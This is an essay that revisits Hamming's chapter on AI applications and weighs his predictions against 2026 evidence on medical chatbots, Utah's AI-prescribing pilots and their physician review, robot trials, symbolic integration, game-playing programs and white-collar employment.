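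Patients working alone have more trouble. Hamming expected "personal programs" to gradually teach people more about diagnosing themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 1,298 members of the British public. When given written medical scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same scenarios with the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Those using the models often left out important details or missed the right answer in the reply.

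All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but it is less clear that people have become better at using a model's advice.

### Whom to sue

Hamming expected the law to hold back machine diagnosis. He told his students that the law forgives a doctor's mistake if the doctor showed "due prudence", then asked whom a patient could sue for a machine's mistake. He suggested the machine, the programmer, the experts who supplied the rules, and the people who detailed or organized those rules. He evidently still assumed that the program would use experts' rules, although his argument for its accuracy didn't depend on them.

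He added that detailed analysis can prove that a program made a mistake, but can't prove it in the same way about a doctor. This is partly right for a program with readable rules. A lawyer could show a pathologist the soybean program's rule for a disease and discover that somebody had written a rainfall condition backwards. But a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the program has a fault. In the Bayes example, a program that tells patients with a 7.5% risk that they probably don't have the disease will be wrong for about one in thirteen of them, even if all its figures are correct. A court would still have to ask whether the program's makers had been careful enough, which is close to asking whether a doctor showed due prudence.

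A neural network has no such rule to print, and nobody can point to the numerical weight that caused a missed cancer. The model's own explanation is not good evidence either, for much the same reason that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted people's accounts of their judgments. However, an investigator can test a model in ways that are impossible with a doctor, such as running the same case a hundred times, changing the patient's age and nothing else, or measuring how often the model fails on a thousand similar cases. These tests could prove that the model handles a certain kind of patient badly, but not explain why. They only work if the company has kept the conversation and the exact version of the model.

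Utah has had to answer Hamming's question in practice, because it lets companies test AI prescribing under agreements that temporarily suspend some state rules. In the first, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company agrees to log every decision point for review, and injured patients keep all their legal remedies against it. Hamming noted that software sellers disclaim "any, and I mean any" responsibility for their products. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

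Each prescription also goes out under a licensed physician's name, which gives patients a person to hold responsible. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the AI, provided they had no direct contact with the patient.

### Who signs the prescription

Hamming predicted that computers would assist with a lot of diagnosis, but that a human doctor would remain "at the end between you and the machine" for a long time. He also doubted that patients with diagnostic programs could get the drugs they needed unless a doctor signed the order. Thirty years later, American state and federal laws still limit prescribing to licensed professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In July 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it had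 not authorized any AI chatbots.

Utah's first exception covers only prescription renewals. Doctronic's chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Under the original agreement, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. Physicians would check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first stage stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move on.

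In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. Alan Smith, who heads the board, told Perrone that the list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. They have since removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

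The evidence for starting the program was thin. In Doctronic's own study of 500 telehealth consultations, its first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, but that is weak evidence that it can detect when a renewal has become unsafe. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Nolla Health's service prescribes acne treatments from $4.99 a month. It accepts only adults, turns away severe cases and chooses from preapproved medicines applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients.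 For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission.

Hamming's forecast therefore holds literally, since a doctor's name is on each of these prescriptions. But he was imagining a doctor who checks the machine's decision before it reaches the patient, and in the later stages most patients will get their medicine before any doctor has looked at the case. The early reviews also can't rule out uncommon errors. A system that made a serious mistake in 3% of its prescriptions would still have about a one in twenty chance of making none in its first 100. That error rate may be acceptable for a skin cream, but with blood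 thinners it could kill people.

Hamming also said that legal problems, rather than engineering, are often the main difficulty with new applications. This was doubtful for the diagnostic programs of his time. Doctors could legally have used them as advisers, but most had little time to type in findings, and keeping the stored knowledge up to date took a lot of work. His remark fits prescribing in 2026 much better. Doctronic and Nolla had working products but needed Utah's permission to use them.

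## Robots, mathematics, games and jobs

The makers of Utah's acne service could set its limits beforehand, but nobody could do that for all of medicine. A similar difference explains many of Hamming's other judgments in chapter 7. He is generally confident about machines when people can specify the task fully in advance, and more cautious when they can't, though he never states this as a principle.

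By 1995 robots were working on production lines for drugs and hard goods, and even assembling computers. Hamming found them "fairly effective" in restricted areas where nothing surprising could happen. Elsewhere, he said, simple robots were often in serious trouble, because "a routine response to nonroutine situations can spell disaster". On a production line, engineers can arrange for each part to arrive in the same place and at the same angle, so a robot can repeat one movement all day. But if a part arrives upside down, a simple robot will make the same movement anyway.

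### Robots aboard ship

Hamming asked his naval students to imagine a mobile robot on a ship. Things fall on the deck by accident, through carelessness or in battle, and stepping over or around them is harder for a robot than for a person. He suggested running the robot along rails on the ceiling, so that fallen objects would not necessarily get in its way even when the ship was moving violently. This is another equivalent job, since the robot has to cross the compartment but doesn't have to walk. The rail also fixes the robot's path, which makes the task easier to specify. Hamming doesn't mention that somebody has to fit the rail past watertight doors, or that an explosion that covers the deck with wreckage may also bend the rail.

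The US Navy tried almost the opposite design for fighting fires. SAFFiR, a robot that Virginia Tech built with Navy money, had two legs and a roughly human shape so that it could work in spaces designed for people. The Office of Naval Research's *Making Sailors 'SAFFiR'* (2015) describes three days of experiments in November 2014 aboard a decommissioned ship, the USS Shadwell. The robot walked across uneven floors, found overheated equipment by thermal imaging and put out a small fire with a hose. It was connected to its power source by a cable, according to gCaptain's *Scientists unveil shipboard firefighting robot*, and the cable would get in the way on a deck full of wreckage. SAFFiR remained a prototype, but by 2021 the program had "evolved", according to the US Navy's *Shipboard Autonomous Firefighting Robot (SAFFIR)*, and its lessons were going into newer prototypes.

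Hamming argued for using robots to fight fires on ships because they can stand more heat than a person in an asbestos suit, and losing a few "is not the same as dead humans". He made the same argument for the Navy's remote-controlled minesweepers, which can sink without killing a crew. A machine that fails more often than a person may still be worth sending if each failure destroys only a machine. Remote control also leaves less to specify in advance, because an operator at a safe distance can deal with surprises. The argument is weaker when people are aboard the burning ship, since their lives may depend on the robot succeeding.

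Since then, the Navy has gone further in keeping people away from mines. *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy retired its only four minesweepers in the Middle East in 2025 but kept other means of finding and destroying mines. The Navy has also been buying more Lionfish drones, partly to detect mines, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. In October 2026, three companies won prizes in a challenge to modernize the Navy's mine countermeasures (Ceder, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*, 2026).

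The work is still slow. The American military announced in August 2026 that it had cleared the Strait of Hormuz, four months after saying clearance was starting (Slayton, 2026, *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). The announcement doesn't show how well the drones performed.

### Brackets, dishes and laundry

Factory robots no longer need every part to arrive in the same position. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of its kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96% success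 rate. Nobody could have specified each grasp of a loose bracket in advance, but the engineers knew which parts and containers the robots would handle.

The trial was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, about a third of ten-bracket sets would contain at least one mistake.

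Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives the model's success rates on other tasks as 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model used for comparison never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten more attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding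 a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Success in the laundry task was easy to define, since every piece had to end up in the drum. But nobody can specify beforehand how a heap of cloth will fold and slip when a hand pulls at it. Hamming's remark about surprises therefore covers two difficulties. A robot may meet a situation its designers did not foresee, or it may be in a familiar situation where the right movement depends on details that change from moment to moment. These models worked in new rooms, at least in simulation, but failed at the laundry task, where the second difficulty arises.

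A test on a real two-armed robot supports Hamming's warning about routine responses. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model guiding the arms from camera images succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control code. When the model could only choose from predefined movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. Each attempt with the camera-guided model cost about $5. Toropov's company, Toloka, sells data and testing for AI.

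Robots are also improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% between August and November 2026. The company, which evaluates robot models, says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Hamming's "no surprises" is therefore now too strict a condition for useful work, but a smoky compartment full of wreckage is still much harder for a robot to handle than a bin of brackets.

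### Integrals and simple expressions

Hamming found it odd that one program of his time could prove theorems in school geometry by itself, while programs for algebra kept needing a person's guidance. The geometry program had a precise goal, the theorem it was to prove. For example, it had to show that a triangle with two equal sides has equal base angles. Most students prove this by drawing a line down the middle of the triangle. The program instead compared triangle ABC with the same triangle read backwards, CBA, found that they were congruent, and concluded that the base angles were equal.

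Calculus offers equally precise goals. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, and a program was doing it by 1953. Integration runs the other way, from a derivative back to the original function, and no short list of steps always works. James Slagle, a blind scientist at MIT, wrote a program for it in his thesis of 1961. It had a table of standard integrals and a collection of transformations, and it tried transformations until it reached something in the table. Take the integral

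∫ 2x cos(x²) dx.

Substituting u = x² turns ∫ 2x cos(x²) dx into ∫ cos u du, which the table gives as sin u, so the answer is sin(x²). Differentiating sin(x²) to get 2x cos(x²) confirms this. Slagle did not have to specify which transformation each problem needed, because the program could recognize when it had finished. Hamming reports that the program could compete with the average MIT engineering undergraduate in both the range of integrals it solved and the cost of solving them.

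"Simplify" is a much vaguer instruction. The two sides of this equation are equal:

1/(x² − 1) = ½ [1/(x − 1) − 1/(x + 1)].

The right-hand side is more useful to someone about to integrate, because each piece is a standard integral, while the left-hand side is more useful to someone about to multiply by x² − 1. Hamming says that what "simplify" means depends on what you are going to do next, and that students rarely get an explicit rule for it. A program can't determine which form is simpler unless somebody also specifies the next step.

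Around 1970 the mathematician Robert Risch published a method for deciding whether an integral has an answer in closed form, meaning one built from familiar functions such as powers, logarithms and sines, and for finding it if it does. The integral of e^(−x²), for example, has none. Hamming had heard of programs that would either find the answer or prove that none existed, but "after years of waiting and waiting" he had not seen one based on the full method. Several computer algebra systems now include large parts of it, but in 2025 the widely used ones still had gaps, mainly for expressions that mix roots with logarithms or exponentials. One obstacle is that the method must keep checking whether complicated expressions equal zero, and no general procedure can always determine that.

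With precise goals, AI has since gone far beyond calculus exercises. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that OpenAI published the proof in a form that a computer can check.

### Music and the choice of notes

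When a task had no such precise goal, Hamming was happy for a person to supply one. He praised a program for chemists that listed possible ways to make a compound, with the cost, reaction times and yield of each. The chemist could explore these and choose one, or go back to an old compound when the price of its ingredients had changed.

Hamming's favourite example of this kind of partnership was the computer music of Mathews and Pierce. A sound is easy to specify completely as a series of wave heights. To reproduce frequencies up to 18,000 cycles per second, about the highest young people can hear, a computer needs at least 36,000 wave heights for each second of music. It can calculate them slowly and play them back later at the right speed. A composer could therefore produce any recordable sound, and Hamming thought the only remaining question was which sounds were worth producing.

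The programs at Bell Laboratories could also choose the notes. They followed established rules of composition and used random numbers where the rules left a choice. But music that follows every rule can still be dull, so somebody has to listen to it and decide what to keep. Hamming thought conductors gained as well as composers, since they could set the timing of each simulated instrument to the millisecond instead of splicing together the best of several performances.

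### Chess, backgammon and Go

Board games have exact rules and a definite winner, so a programmer can specify the goal completely. Hamming said it appeared to be only a matter of time before a machine beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The win came about two years after Hamming's lecture and 39 years after Newell and Simon predicted it would take ten years.

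Hamming passed on a report that a backgammon program had beaten all the winners of a recent contest in Italy. He may have been thinking of a 1979 match in Monte Carlo, where Hans Berliner's program beat the new world champion, the Italian Luigi Villa, by 7–1. Berliner admitted that the dice had favoured his program. Better evidence was available by the time of the lectures, because in 1993 TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, had lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by only one point over 40 games.

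Go was still hard, and Hamming called it simple "in the rules only". A player usually has a couple of hundred possible moves, compared with a few dozen in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. It is also hard to write a formula for who is ahead, whereas a chess program can make a fair start by counting pieces. In 1998 the strong amateur Martin Müller gave a leading program a head start of 29 stones and still won. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4–1 in March 2016.

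All three judgments were sound, but Hamming was unhappy about how the machines won. Chess programs examined millions of positions per second, while people reported considering perhaps 50 to 100 before a move. He described this as solving the problem "by volume of computations" rather than by insight, though he admitted he didn't know what insight meant. He complained that researchers had taken up games to study human thought but had then made winning the goal.

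This complaint is in some tension with his own advice. A chess program that calculates instead of imitating a grandmaster is doing an equivalent job, just as an aeroplane does without flapping its wings. The complaint makes sense only if the purpose was to learn about people, because a machine that finds good moves in an entirely different way is poor evidence about them. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions per second, fits his description well.

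TD-Gammon already existed when Hamming lectured, but it doesn't fit this description. This neural network learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and it looked only a couple of moves ahead. Experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its play. AlphaGo also relied on learned judgment, and in its first match against a professional it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. People learned something about the games from both programs, but it is more doubtful that they learned much about human thinking, since no person learns backgammon by playing more than a million games.

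### Jobs and retraining

Hamming thought computers had both destroyed and created so many jobs that it was hopeless to ask which number was larger. But he believed the jobs disappearing were mostly lower-level and the new ones mostly higher-level. He saw no real evidence that training would enable most workers to move up, and had long said publicly that he doubted many coal miners would make useful programmers. Almost anyone can "program" a cash machine by pressing its buttons, he said, but real programming means analysing a situation carefully and then specifying in detail what the machine should do.

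In recent American figures, by contrast, white-collar jobs are the ones disappearing. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

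The study suggests AI only as a possible cause. The shortfall against the old trend could also be due to higher interest rates or to firms having hired too many people just after the pandemic. The decline began in the spring of 2023, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. Plenty of white-collar work is also routine rather than higher-level, so if most of the missing jobs were clerical, the shortfall would support Hamming.

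AI now writes much of the code that Hamming doubted miners could learn to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the firm did not have to undo a larger share of them. Some of the increase may have come from the order itself. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Writing code was evidently not the only thing limiting new software. Somebody still has to work out what a program should do and check that it does it, which is close to what Hamming meant by programming.

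These studies measured the output of people who were already developing software, so they provide little evidence about retraining. Bit Source, a small new software company in the coal town of Pikeville, Kentucky, came closer to Hamming's example. In 2015 it set out to turn laid-off miners into programmers. More than 900 people applied, and it hired about ten. Those recruits learned to write software, but the company had selected so few applicants that their success doesn't show whether the others could have learned too.
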